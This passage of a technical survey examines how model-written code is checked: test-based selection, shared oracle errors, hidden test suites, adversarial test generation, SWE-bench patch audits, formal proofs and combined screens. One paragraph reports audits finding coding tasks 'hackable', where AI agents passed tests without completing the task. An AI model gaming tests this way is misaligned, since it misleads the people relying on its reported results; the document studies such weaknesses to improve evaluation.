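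Suppose a model writes ten programs for `max_subarray`, six like E and four like C. It also writes ten tests. Eight use arrays with positive numbers and have the right answers. One correctly expects -1 for `[-3,-1,-2]`, and one wrongly expects 0 for `[-2,-5]`. Each group passes nine tests, so E's group scores 6 × 9 = 54 and C's scores 4 × 9 = 36. The system chooses E despite the wrong test. If the model had written six programs like C and four like E, the system would have chosen C.

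The method raised the share of HumanEval problems that a Codex model solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8%. One task was to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226 tests, while the group of 61 correct programs passed 218. The correct group still scored higher because it contained more programs.

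Like AlphaCode's grouping, the method relies on wrong programs seldom agreeing with each other. With a weaker Codex model, the top group was wrong on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had written a correct program for each of the 53. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the task. In one of the other cases, the description ambiguously asked for the sum of the "first index value, last index value", and a group of four programs that added up the whole list outranked three that correctly added the first and last values.

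Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares a newer technique with it, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses it, using agreement with programs to discard invalid tests.

### When the oracle shares the mistake

The greatest danger for an oracle is that it makes the same mistake as the candidate. Suppose the model behind C thinks that an empty run counts, and it also writes the oracle. The last line might then be

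```python
               for j in range(i, n + 1))
```

The oracle now includes the empty run and returns 0 for `[-1]`. Its answers match C's on all 39 lists and differ from E's on three, so the harness accepts C, which is wrong, and rejects E, which is correct. The sample test cannot expose the faulty oracle, because its answer is 6 with or without the empty run.

Using different algorithms does not always prevent shared errors. In Coppit and colleagues' study, Galileo's main solver and the oracle agreed, but Galileo's second solver, which used another method, gave a different answer. The researchers assumed that the second solver was wrong, but all three programs lacked a check that the specification should have required. The two methods give nearly the same answers only if failures are sufficiently unlikely, and the programs should have refused the input. The error was noticed only because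 the second method went wrong in a different way.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, studied shared mistakes by adding a false sentence to programming tasks, such as a statement that the input list is sorted. They left the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task. A verifier given the same false sentence wrote tests, and the system selected the program that passed the most of these tests. The table shows the results on HumanEval+ as percentages of tasks, first without the false sentence and then with it.

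| Model | Selected program was correct | A correct program existed but was not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.07 → 77.03 | 12.41 → 12.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 85.23 → 75.17 | 8.05 → 9.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.81 → 72.00 | 4.73 → 12.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.86 → 63.89 | 21.43 → 25.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.67 → 73.33 | 8.67 → 13.33 |

Across all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the false sentence lowered the share of correct selections by 8.43 percentage points. About half of this loss came from tasks where the model no longer wrote any correct program. The other half came from worse selection, as the share of tasks where the model wrote a correct program that was not selected rose by 4.31 points.

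The verifier's tests explain part of the second effect. The share of unsorted lists in the 32B model's HumanEval+ tests fell from 40.6% without the false sentence to 21.8% with it. A true but irrelevant sentence made little difference (41.8%), so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. In one task, the selected program treated every number after the first even number in a list as even. This is wrong even for some sorted lists, such as `[2,3]`, but the verifier's tests contained no list that exposed the error.

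More tests from the same source hardly helped. Raising the number from 5 to 30 left the rate of overlooked programs on HumanEval+ unchanged for the 7B model. With the same 64 programs, removing the false sentence from the verifier's prompt lowered the rate by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on the verifier. In another experiment, separately checking each program's robustness without relying on the false sentence raised the share of correct selections from 77.0% to 81.8%, while extra tests raised it to 78.0%.

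He and colleagues inserted the false sentences deliberately and used fairly weak models, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in practice. They do suggest an advantage of exhaustive testing. If a verifier's tests are based on the false assumption that every list contains a positive number, they may never include `[-1]`, but a loop over all short lists will. The expected answers can still be wrong. To reduce that risk, the evaluator can ask someone who has not seen the candidate to write the oracle from the original specification, then check the oracle's answers by hand for a few of the smallest inputs.

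### Asking a model to judge the answers

For some tasks, even a slow solution is hard to write. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, describe a method that needs neither an oracle nor a second candidate:

1. A model reads the specification and lists different situations that the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each situation, and the system runs the candidate on them.
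3. A model sees the specification, one input and the candidate's output, but not the code. It decides whether the output is correct.
4. The system accepts the program if the share of outputs judged correct reaches a threshold, such as 80%.

For C, the model might see the list `[-3,-1,-2]` and the output 0. It only has to establish that no run in the list adds up to 0. Hiding the code matters because a model that reads a program tends to follow the program's logic instead of the specification's. In one example, a program named the wrong winner of a game in which two players take turns. A model that read the code accepted it and repeated the wrong result for an input of its own. When the model saw only an input and the output, it detected the contradiction.

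The researchers compared the method with asking a model to read the code and reason about it. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if they are no better than chance. CoCoClaNeL is a set of human-written programs for Codeforces problems.

| Model | LiveCodeBench: reading the code | LiveCodeBench: judging outputs | CoCoClaNeL: reading the code | CoCoClaNeL: judging outputs |
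|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.612 | 0.661 | 0.186 | 0.246 |
| Devstral Small 24B | 0.463 | 0.508 | 0.212 | 0.261 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.464 | 0.606 | 0.332 | 0.431 |

Judging outputs was better in all six comparisons, but the verdicts on CoCoClaNeL were still unreliable. The figures may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose the 80% threshold after seeing which one worked best. The method used 12 to 22 times as many tokens as reading the code, partly because the model often had to repair its test inputs.

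However, judging outputs gave more consistent verdicts than reading the code. Tambon and Papadakis ran each method three times and counted the programs that the model called wrong at least once. When the model judged outputs, 74% to 98% of these programs were actually wrong and were called wrong in all three runs, compared with 56% to 85% when it read the code.

The method can miss bugs that cause crashes. If an input crashes the program, the system cannot determine whether the input or the program is at fault, so it tries to repair the input and eventually discards it. One faulty program called itself endlessly whenever its first number was larger than its second. The system discarded every input of that kind and accepted the program based on the others. An input validator would have shown that the discarded inputs were valid, and therefore that the program was at fault.

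## What larger hidden test suites establish and miss

Small tests cannot reveal that a program is slow or mishandles huge numbers. Benchmarks therefore base their final verdicts on larger hidden suites that also contain long and extreme inputs. These suites catch many more wrong programs, but a program that passes all of them can still be wrong.

### Why no finite suite is a proof

The `max_subarray` task sets no limit on the size of the integers, so there are infinitely many valid lists, and a suite can contain only finitely many of them. Take any suite that lacks the list `[7,-2,7,31]`, and add two lines to the start of E:

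```python
    if nums == [7, -2, 7, 31]:
        return 0
```

The altered program passes the suite but is wrong, because the right answer for that list is 43. Adding the list to the suite doesn't solve the problem, since the same trick works with any other missing list.

Tests can prove correctness when combined with other knowledge. If a task has few enough valid inputs to test them all, a program that passes every test is correct. If the code shows that a function computes a polynomial in one variable of degree at most *d*, and the right answer is also such a polynomial, then correct outputs on *d* + 1 different inputs prove the function correct, because two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree on at most *d* inputs. Evaluators seldom know anything this specific about a generated program.

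### The 3/*n* rule

Tests can also support a weaker conclusion, about how often a program fails. Suppose it fails on a share *q* of the inputs that an evaluator might draw at random. It passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% bound is the value of *q* for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

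After 100 passes and no failures, the evaluator can put the failure rate below about 3%, and after 1,000 passes below about 0.3%. Putting it below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that a program that passed has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the bound. As with the sample tests, that chance also depends on how good the model's programs usually are.

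The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. On random lists of nine integers from -10 to 10, C fails 0.13% of the time, so it has about a 28% chance of passing 1,000 such tests. If C passes, the resulting bound of 0.3% would be correct for lists of that kind, but a user whose lists each contain a single integer from the same range would get a wrong answer 47.6% of the time.

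The evaluator also has to choose the program before seeing the results. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs that each fail on 4% of inputs. About 17 of them will pass 100 tests by luck, and an evaluator who keeps only those will wrongly conclude that each fails on less than 3% of inputs. Running new tests on the 17 would correct the error.

Benchmark tests rarely meet these conditions. A problem setter includes an all-negative list because programmers often mishandle it, rather than drawing it at random from users' lists. Many tests are altered copies of one another, so a program that passes one is likely to pass the others. Most contest problems have no users, so there is no natural distribution to sample from. Passing 200 benchmark tests therefore doesn't show that a program's failure rate is below 1.5%. Deliberately chosen tests are often better than random ones at finding faults, but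 they don't show how common failures are.

### How evaluators enlarge a suite

Mutation makes new inputs by changing existing ones. EvalPlus (2023) popularised a version for HumanEval and MBPP that changes each value according to its type. It might change an integer by one or delete an item from a list. Mutated inputs tend to resemble the originals. The `max_subarray` sample has five positive numbers, and a mutation has to remove or change all five before the list can expose C.

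A generator is a program that prints a new test input each time it runs. A language model can write a short generator for lists of 200,000 numbers, although it could not reliably write out such a list itself. The generator can also follow the task's constraints, which mutation of existing inputs often breaks.

Adversarial search starts from a particular program and looks for an input that makes it fail. The CodeHacker system of Shi and colleagues does this after repairing its validators and checkers. A language model reads the program, identifies a possible weakness and can run the program on small inputs to check. It can also use Python to check, for instance, whether a value will exceed the 64-bit limit. The system then tries to build an input that exploits the weakness. A separate method attacks programs that compare texts by hashing (reducing each text to a number). It constructs two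 different texts with the same number, which random testing would almost never produce.

The attack succeeds if the input is valid, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. With DeepSeek V3.2, the system broke 64.83% of the wrong programs it attacked, all of which had passed an existing test suite. Without the model's reasoning mode, the figure was 23.76%. Adding the successful inputs to CodeContests+ had the following effect:

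| Tests | Ordinary problems: wrong programs rejected | Ordinary problems: correct programs accepted | Special judging: wrong programs rejected | Special judging: correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 85.72% | 96.02% | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With the new inputs | 96.31% | 95.86% | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The system designed its attacks for wrong programs from the same dataset, so the new inputs may catch fewer of the wrong programs that models write later. Rescoring five model configurations with adversarial tests lowered their scores by only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini overtook Gemini 3 Flash, but the two were 0.2 points apart before and after.

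Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, compared several methods for generating tests on 41 recent Codeforces problems. Language models wrote 596 programs that passed all the sample tests, but at least 63 of these contained logical errors. The table shows what share of these 63 programs a random selection of each method's inputs caught on average.

| Source of the inputs | 1 input | 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
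|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 22.3% | 72.9% | 95.2% |
| Generators, as in CodeContests+ | 20.5% | 64.4% | 80.9% |
| Mutation, as in EvalPlus | 12.3% | 52.0% | 71.1% |
| Mutation, as in CodeContests | 7.5% | 33.2% | 50.5% |
| Simple random generator | 17.5% | 31.6% | 45.3% |

The agent had the problem statement and one correct solution, but could not see the faulty programs. It could run its inputs on the correct solution and revise them. The EvalPlus row probably understates how well the original method performs, because that method relies on Python's types. These problems use plain text as input, so the rebuilt version could only distinguish numbers from words.

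Fifty random inputs caught fewer than half of the faults, partly because the generator produced no usable inputs for some problems and partly because some faults hardly ever appear on random inputs. If every fault had a 17.5% chance of appearing on each input, 50 inputs would have caught nearly all of them. All the percentages may be too high, since the 63 programs include only those that at least one method exposed as faulty.

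### How many tests are enough?

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses linear algebra to limit the number of tests a problem needs. It puts the test results in a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes.

For `max_subarray`, take C and two cruder programs. One returns the sum of the whole list and the other returns the largest single number.

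| Wrong program | `[-3,-1,-2]` | `[-5]` | `[2,3]` | `[4,-1]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the whole list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest single number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of independent columns, meaning columns of which none is a combination of the others. Here it is 3, because the first column is the sum of the second and the fourth, so the tests in the other three columns are enough to catch all three programs. In general, any set of independent columns as large as the rank gives enough tests. Every other column is a combination of those columns, so a program with zeros in all of them would have zeros in the rest of its row too. It would then have passed the whole suite, but the matrix contains only programs that failed at least one test.

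The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed, and fewer may be enough. In the example, `[-3,-1,-2]` and `[2,3]` catch all three programs, although they don't distinguish C from the program that sums the whole list.

The guarantee covers only the wrong programs in the matrix. Suppose a new program returns the first number whenever every number is negative, and is otherwise correct. It passes `[-5]`, `[2,3]` and `[4,-1]`, the three tests kept under the rank argument, and fails only the discarded test, `[-3,-1,-2]`. An evaluator who deletes tests because they are redundant for old programs can miss faults in new ones.

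Luo and colleagues used the method mainly to choose a small, varied set of wrong programs for judging test generators. Their benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs across 877 problems. The number of programs chosen for each problem equals the rank, so about 11 tests per problem, on average, would catch all the collected errors. This figure excludes programs that ran out of time or failed more than 80% of the tests. The best test generation method they tried caught only about 60% of the chosen programs.

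The matrix also depends on the official tests, which the researchers treat as a complete definition of correctness, so a wrong program that passes all of them never enters the matrix.

### Wrong programs that official tests accepted

Xie and colleagues looked for such programs on AtCoder. They took 106 problems with a single right answer for each input and collected up to the first 200 accepted C++ submissions that compiled for each problem, for a total of 20,375 programs written by people. Five coding agents then wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. The agents saw the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the programs being audited.

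A program's failure on one of these inputs could also be the fault of the test, so the researchers checked each one in several ways:

- **Expected output.** They ran eight accepted solutions and took the majority answer. One of the eight was the solution the agents had seen.
- **Disputes.** If other accepted programs disagreed with the expected output, the researchers ran more of them or computed the answer by brute force.
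- **Validity.** A language model wrote an input validator from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge. The validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one.
- **Repetition.** They reran each failing program to make sure that it failed every time.

The main list comes from OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4. Its tests initially flagged 746 programs, and the checks reduced the number to 589:

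| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the agent's tests | 746 |
| Exceeded the time limit when rerun on the official tests | −10 |
| Did not fail consistently | −7 |
| Expected output contradicted by a larger group of accepted programs | −125 |
| Error within the tolerance for decimals | −15 |
| Confirmed as wrong | 589 |

Of the 125 tests withdrawn for a bad expected output, 123 were for a single problem. When the researchers compared the eight solutions' answer with those of 200 accepted programs, it was the outlier. Agreement among eight solutions is therefore not always reliable, even when the official judge has accepted them all. Larger groups can share an error too. On another problem, a newly written reference solver misread the statement in the same way as the faulty submissions, and only brute force revealed the mistake.

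The 589 programs are 2.9% of those audited and cover 74 of the 106 problems. Of these programs, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. Some failed on tiny inputs. One, which had to find the longest repeated piece of a text, returned 0 instead of 1 for the two-letter text `aa`. The small tests described earlier might well have caught it.

The other four agents' tests each exposed between 514 and 597 wrong programs. Together, the five agents found 906 different wrong programs, or 4.4% of the sample, including 317 that Codex missed. The researchers dropped another 1,094 programs because they failed only on invalid inputs, and removed 24 false alarms caused by decimal rounding. Some of the 1,094 may also be wrong, since nobody generated valid inputs to replace the invalid ones.

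A second round of checks with independently written solvers confirmed 905 of the 906, and one of the researchers confirmed the remaining one by hand. The researchers also reviewed a random sample of 202 findings and overturned none. The 3/*n* rule would put the share of mistaken findings below about 1.5%, and the more cautious formula they used gives an upper limit of 1.87%.

The 906 is a minimum for this sample, which contains 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems, and is not an error rate for the whole site. It also doesn't show that the agents' tests should replace the official ones. On 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% when rerun, the five agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random tests caught 82.7%. These figures exclude programs that failed only because they were too slow. The official and agents' tests miss different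 programs, so running both would catch more.

Errors in official verdicts also distort studies that use those verdicts to evaluate other tests. A test that exposes a bug in one of the 906 programs would count as a false reject. Shi and colleagues' tests accepted slightly fewer of the programs judged correct, which they attribute to hidden bugs of this kind. The AtCoder results make that explanation plausible, although Shi and colleagues used programs from a different dataset.

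### What added tests do to correct programs

A program has to pass every test, so adding tests never increases the number of false accepts and never decreases the number of false rejects. This assumes that programs behave the same way each time they run.

Across 257 contest problems, the added tests in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%, but they also cut the share of supposedly correct programs that passed from 99.99% to 89.98%. On 20 of those problems, the pass rate for supposedly correct programs fell by more than 50 percentage points.

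The table applies the formulas from the section on sample tests to these averages to show how the meaning of a verdict changes. It assumes that the labels are right and that the model writes a correct program either 10% or 90% of the time.

| Correct before testing | Tests | Correct, given a pass | Correct, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Original | 57% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | With added tests | 83% | 1% |
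| 90% | Original | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | With added tests | 99.7% | 48% |

The added tests clearly improve evaluation of the weak model, but the strong model's passes were already reliable, and almost half of its failures would now be correct programs wrongly rejected. Evaluators therefore need to check the tests more carefully as models improve.

Some of these apparently false rejections are correct, however. A program labelled correct can fail a new test because the test is invalid or too slow, the problem has several right answers, or the program is wrong. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong programs that the old tests had accepted. They rejected only three programs labelled correct, and manual inspection confirmed that those labels were mistaken. On another problem, the new tests were so slow that most of the correct programs timed out.

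The researchers filtered the new tests, removing a test if more than 20% of the correct programs timed out on it or more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer, up to a limit for each problem. They then dropped any problem on which the remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. These rules assume that a test is probably at fault if a large group of accepted programs fails it. If the whole group shares a bug, the filter may delete the test that exposed it. The 83% and 48% above come from the unfiltered tests, so the final dataset should do better.

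### Weak tests for software repair

Tests for repairs to real software, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, have the same problems, and nobody has hundreds of accepted patches (proposed code changes) to compare.

A task is hackable if a program can pass its tests without completing the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks in which AI agents found 323 (16%) hackable. A language model judged whether the hacks were real, and people checked 49 of the environments. The paper's own audit of SWE-bench Verified instead confirmed hacks by running them and comparing them with the official patch. The 16% is a share of tasks, so it does not show how many passing solutions are wrong.

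In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach, and made plausible but incorrect patches to find further gaps. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent fell to fifth place, with its score dropping from 78.80% to 62.20%.

According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that were too strict. These tests were tied to particular behaviour of the official patch, so a valid patch that solved the problem differently could have failed. Yu and colleagues revised or removed them.

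For 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), *Probe to Generate* (2026) found at least one altered version of the code that passed all the existing tests. This shows that the tests leave some behaviour unchecked, but the altered version is not necessarily wrong, since the issue may allow that behaviour too. Lenient tests were also the most common fault in *swe bench pro is even worse*, one person's audit of 100 random tasks from the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

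Deciding whether a passing patch is wrong can be difficult even with a counterexample. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two language models judged patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. The researchers confirmed errors with counterexamples and turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests. They kept a test only if the official patch and every patch not labelled as wrong passed it. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches labelled as wrong without seeing the models' verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed that 12 were.

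### Proof against a formal specification

A proof can cover every valid input, which no finite suite of tests can do in general. It needs a formal specification, which puts the precondition and postcondition in exact mathematical terms. For a list of *n* numbers *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, the postcondition of `max_subarray` for a result *r* is

$$r=\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}a_k\ \text{ for some } 0\le i<j\le n,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}a_k\le r\ \text{ for all } 0\le i<j\le n$$

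The left half requires *r* to be the sum of some run, and the right half requires that no run has a larger sum.

The proof that E satisfies this uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true after each number the program reads. Here the invariant is that `cur` is the largest sum of a run ending at that number and `best` is the largest sum of any run so far. It is true after the first number, when only one run exists. If it is true after one number, it is also true after the next, because the best run ending there either extends the previous one or starts at the new number. So it is true at the end of any list, and `best` is the right answer. A program called a verifier can check each step of this argument.

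The proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may itself be incomplete or wrong. Without the right half of the postcondition, a program that always returns the first number would pass. If the author writes *i* ≤ *j* instead of *i* < *j*, the specification allows an empty run with sum 0, so the verifier would accept a proof of C but could not accept one of E. Even the correct postcondition doesn't limit running time, and both D and E satisfy it.

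*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) found that such gaps can survive expert review. The benchmark contains 1,006 contest problems with specifications and proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. At least two experts reviewed each problem. The researchers then tested the specifications by pairing valid inputs with wrong outputs, which a complete postcondition should reject. Their tool could turn 85% of the postconditions into runnable checks, and people reviewed the rest. This process revealed 60 incomplete postconditions.

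One of these specifications was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning -1 twice if the number is absent. It did not require each position to be either -1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer `[-9,-8]`. A program that returned such an answer could have had a valid proof that it met the specification. The added tests exposed the gap, but the wrong outputs were also a finite sample, so they cannot show that the revised specifications are complete.

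A verifier can also accept a program too easily if the proof contains commands that tell it to assume a fact without checking. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues disabled these commands and then tested ten models from late 2025 and early 2026. The results for the strongest, GPT-5.5, with one attempt per problem, were:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.16% |
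| Write the proof, given the program and specification | 13.82% |
| Write all three from the description | 6.76% |

The proof scores are low partly because they reflect a single attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 used the verifier's error messages to repair its proofs, and proved 14.5% after one round and 48.5% after ten. These programs were all correct, so a failed proof is only weak evidence that a program is wrong. A successful proof is strong evidence that the program meets its specification, but not that it is correct in ways the specification leaves out.

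Proofs are also possible for repairs to existing software. *SWE-Proof* (2026) requires a specification to accept a program modelled on the official patch and to reject versions with the original bug. The specifications rejected all 1,709 buggy versions for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also altered the programs to look for further gaps in the specifications, and required each final patch to pass the project's hidden tests. In 23 cases, a patch needed more than one run to pass because the project's tests gave inconsistent results.

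## Combining the checks into one decision

Evaluators usually accept a program only if it passes every check. How well this works depends on whether the checks are wrong about the same programs and on what the evaluators do with the programs that pass.

### The order of the checks

A program is rejected as soon as it fails one check, so the order of the checks affects the running time but not the verdict, as long as each check gives the same result every time. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs. Parsing takes a millisecond per program and rejects 2% of them, the sample test takes 0.05 seconds and rejects half of the rest, and the full hidden suite takes 20 seconds. In that order, the suite runs on only 490 programs and the whole job takes about 2.7 hours. Running the suite on all 1,000 would take 5.6 hours.

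The fastest check should not always go first, because it may reject almost nothing. Let check 1 take time *t*<sub>1</sub> and reject a share *r*<sub>1</sub> of programs, and likewise for check 2. If the checks reject independently of each other, running check 1 first takes *t*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)*t*<sub>2</sub> per program on average. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that check 1 should go first when

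$$\frac{t_1}{r_1}<\frac{t_2}{r_2}$$

An import lookup that takes 0.01 seconds per program and rejects one program in 1,000 takes an average of ten seconds per rejection. The sample test above averages 0.1 seconds per rejection, so it should run first, even though it takes five times as long per program. Some checks have to run in a fixed order, since a program has to parse before it can run. An evaluator who wants to know everything wrong with a program, not just whether to accept it, has to run the later checks even after a failure.

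### What another check adds

Adding a check can only remove programs from the accepted set. Like adding a test to a suite, it cannot increase false accepts or reduce false rejects.

The number of false accepts a new check removes depends on which wrong programs the earlier checks let through. Suppose that 30 of 100 wrong programs pass one check and 30 pass another. If the two checks err independently, about nine programs pass both. If both accept the same 30, the second check removes no false accepts. Candidate C passes the parser, the interface check and the sample, and it would also pass its author's own tests if they allowed an empty run. Those four passes give no evidence that C handles an all-negative list correctly, because none of the checks used such a list with the right answer.

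False rejects accumulate as checks are added. If two checks each reject 2% of correct programs, together they reject between 2% and 4%. Ten such checks with independent errors reject about 18%.

To decide whether a new check is worthwhile, the evaluator needs two numbers, both measured on programs that passed the earlier checks. Let *s*′ be the share of the correct ones that pass the new check, and *f*′ the share of the wrong ones. Then

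$$\frac{\text{correct programs accepted}}{\text{wrong programs accepted}}\;\text{(after)}=\frac{s'}{f'}\times\frac{\text{correct programs accepted}}{\text{wrong programs accepted}}\;\text{(before)}$$

If *s*′ is smaller than *f*′, wrong programs make up a larger share of the accepted set than before, even though their number has not risen.

### A screen that kept the failures

This can happen in practice. Usami and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ("Flash" below) and gpt-oss-120b, to write programs with at least three tests each. Each model made four attempts at each of 32 HumanEvalPlus tasks, and later at each of 32 others.

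The structural part of the screen required that the program and its tests compile, that the program define the named function, and that the tests include at least three different assertions that call it. The second part ran the model's own tests. The researchers also ran the benchmark's expanded suite on every program that compiled, including those the screen had rejected, so they could count both the incorrect programs it accepted and the correct programs it rejected.

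| Cohort and model | Compiled: passed / failed the suite | Kept by the screen: passed / failed the suite | Share of failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Flash | 119 / 4 | 76 / 4 | 3.3% → 5.0% |
| First, gpt-oss | 113 / 15 | 93 / 7 | 11.7% → 7.0% |
| Second, Flash | 113 / 13 | 79 / 4 | 10.3% → 4.8% |
| Second, gpt-oss | 112 / 15 | 98 / 9 | 11.8% → 8.4% |

For Flash in the first cohort, the screen kept all four failing programs and dropped 43 of the 119 that passed. Checking only that the programs compiled would have produced a larger set with a slightly smaller share of failing programs.

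All four failures were on HumanEval/151, the task with the ambiguous word "integer". One of the failing programs came with a test that expected the list `[1.0, 3.0]` to give 10. The test was based on the same interpretation of "integer" as the program, so it could not catch the error.

In the other three rows, the screen removed 23 failing programs and 68 passing ones. Eight of the 23 had passed HumanEval's original tests, so the models' own tests found some faults that the original tests miss. Adding the structural part to the models' tests removed only two more failing programs across all four rows, along with 17 more passing ones.

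The failure rates are imprecise because the failures come from a handful of tasks. The 95% interval for Flash's 5.0% failure rate runs from 0% to 16%. The counts of rejected programs are more informative, and the researchers investigated where the rejected programs in the first cohort came from.

### Why the screen rejected working programs

In the first cohort, the screen rejected 63 programs that passed the expanded suite. Nine passed their own tests but broke the structural rule, and the other 54 failed their own tests. Usami and colleagues replaced each of these 54 with the benchmark's reference solution and ran the same tests again. The reference failed in 53 cases, so the program's code was usually not the problem.

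For Flash, the most common problem was that the tests tried to import the function from a separate module that did not exist. This happened in 23 cases, and in 21 of them the module was called `solution`. The harness ran the program and its tests together as a single file, but the prompt had not specified a module name or where the tests would run. These failures therefore reflect a gap in the execution contract, not a programming error.

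When the researchers made the program available under the name that the tests expected, 22 of the 23 ran to the end. Applied to every saved program, this change had the following effect on Flash:

| Cohort | Kept before | Kept after | Added programs that passed the suite | Added programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Second | 83 | 98 | 14 | 1 |

It made no difference to gpt-oss, whose 19 self-test failures in the first cohort were all failed assertions. Most of the remaining rejections came from wrong expected values, such as the character-code sum of 213 described earlier. Two of Flash's test scripts contained contradictory assertions. Both were for HumanEval/103, where the function must return the rounded average of a range of integers in binary. Each script required the answer for 1 and 2 to be both `0b1` and `0b10`, so no ordinary function could pass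 it.

A failed self-test therefore has at least three possible causes (the program, the test and the way the harness runs them), and a single "rejected" label doesn't show which one applies. Keeping the error type, as the researchers did here, takes almost no extra work and shows which rejections are worth rechecking.

### Keeping programs and choosing one

A screen can have very different effects for someone collecting training data, who wants many good programs, than for a user, who wants one program for each task.

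To simulate the second goal, Usami and colleagues took the four programs for each task and returned the first one that passed the screen, or nothing if none did. The table shows how many of the 32 tasks resulted in a program that passed the suite, a program that failed it, or nothing.

| Cohort and model | Compilation only | Full screen |
|---|---|---|
| First, Flash | 31 / 1 / 0 | 29 / 1 / 2 |
| First, gpt-oss | 28 / 4 / 0 | 24 / 3 / 5 |
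| Second, Flash | 29 / 3 / 0 | 29 / 2 / 1 |
| Second, gpt-oss | 28 / 4 / 0 | 27 / 3 / 2 |

The full screen never increased the number of passing programs returned. It returned fewer failing programs, but only because it returned nothing for some tasks, and it never replaced a failing program with a passing one. These results depend partly on the order of the attempts. Over all 24 possible orders, the screen gained between zero and two tasks for Flash in the second cohort, while for gpt-oss it lost at least one task in every order.

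Supplying the missing module names did not help here either, although it recovered 34 passing programs. Most belonged to tasks that already had a passing program to return. In the second cohort, the one failing program it caused to be accepted made the result slightly worse in four of the 24 orders.

These tasks were easy for both models. At least 88% of compiled programs passed the suite, so the screen had few wrong programs to remove. It might well be worth using on harder tasks.

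### Learning the checks from examples

Usami and colleagues fixed their screen in advance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's AutoPyVerifier instead searches for a set of checks whose joint verdict matches known labels. For code, they used GPT-4.1's answers to 182 LiveCodeBench problems, with a label from the benchmark showing whether each answer was correct. The search has four steps:

1. A language model writes up to three sets of small Python functions. Each function returns true or false for an answer.
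2. The system scores every set and picks the most promising one.
3. The language model, now acting as a critic, sees up to ten answers that the set wrongly accepted and ten that it wrongly rejected, and describes the set's weaknesses.
4. The model uses this criticism to write up to three revised sets. The search then returns to step 2, for 20 rounds in all.

The score in step 2 is

$$F_1+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}}-\beta m+\gamma b$$

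*F*<sub>1</sub> measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. The second term gives a bonus to sets that the search has rarely picked, where *t* is the number of times it has picked this set and *T* is the total number of picks so far. The third term penalises sets with many functions (*m*). The last term gives a bonus (*b* = 1) to sets that classify more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the wrong answers correctly. After the last round, the system returns the set with the highest *F*<sub>1</sub>, choosing the smaller set if two are tied.

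The best result for code came from GPT-5.4, which ended with five checks:

| Check | What passes |
|---|---|
| Code present | Several lines that look like code, with no placeholder text |
| Parseable | An answer reported to parse or, without a report, one that does not break off in mid-expression |
| Interface | The required class or method name or, for scripts, any sign of reading input or printing |
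| Tests | All reported tests passed, or no report exists |
| No doubts | No phrases such as "probably", "maybe" or "let's try" |

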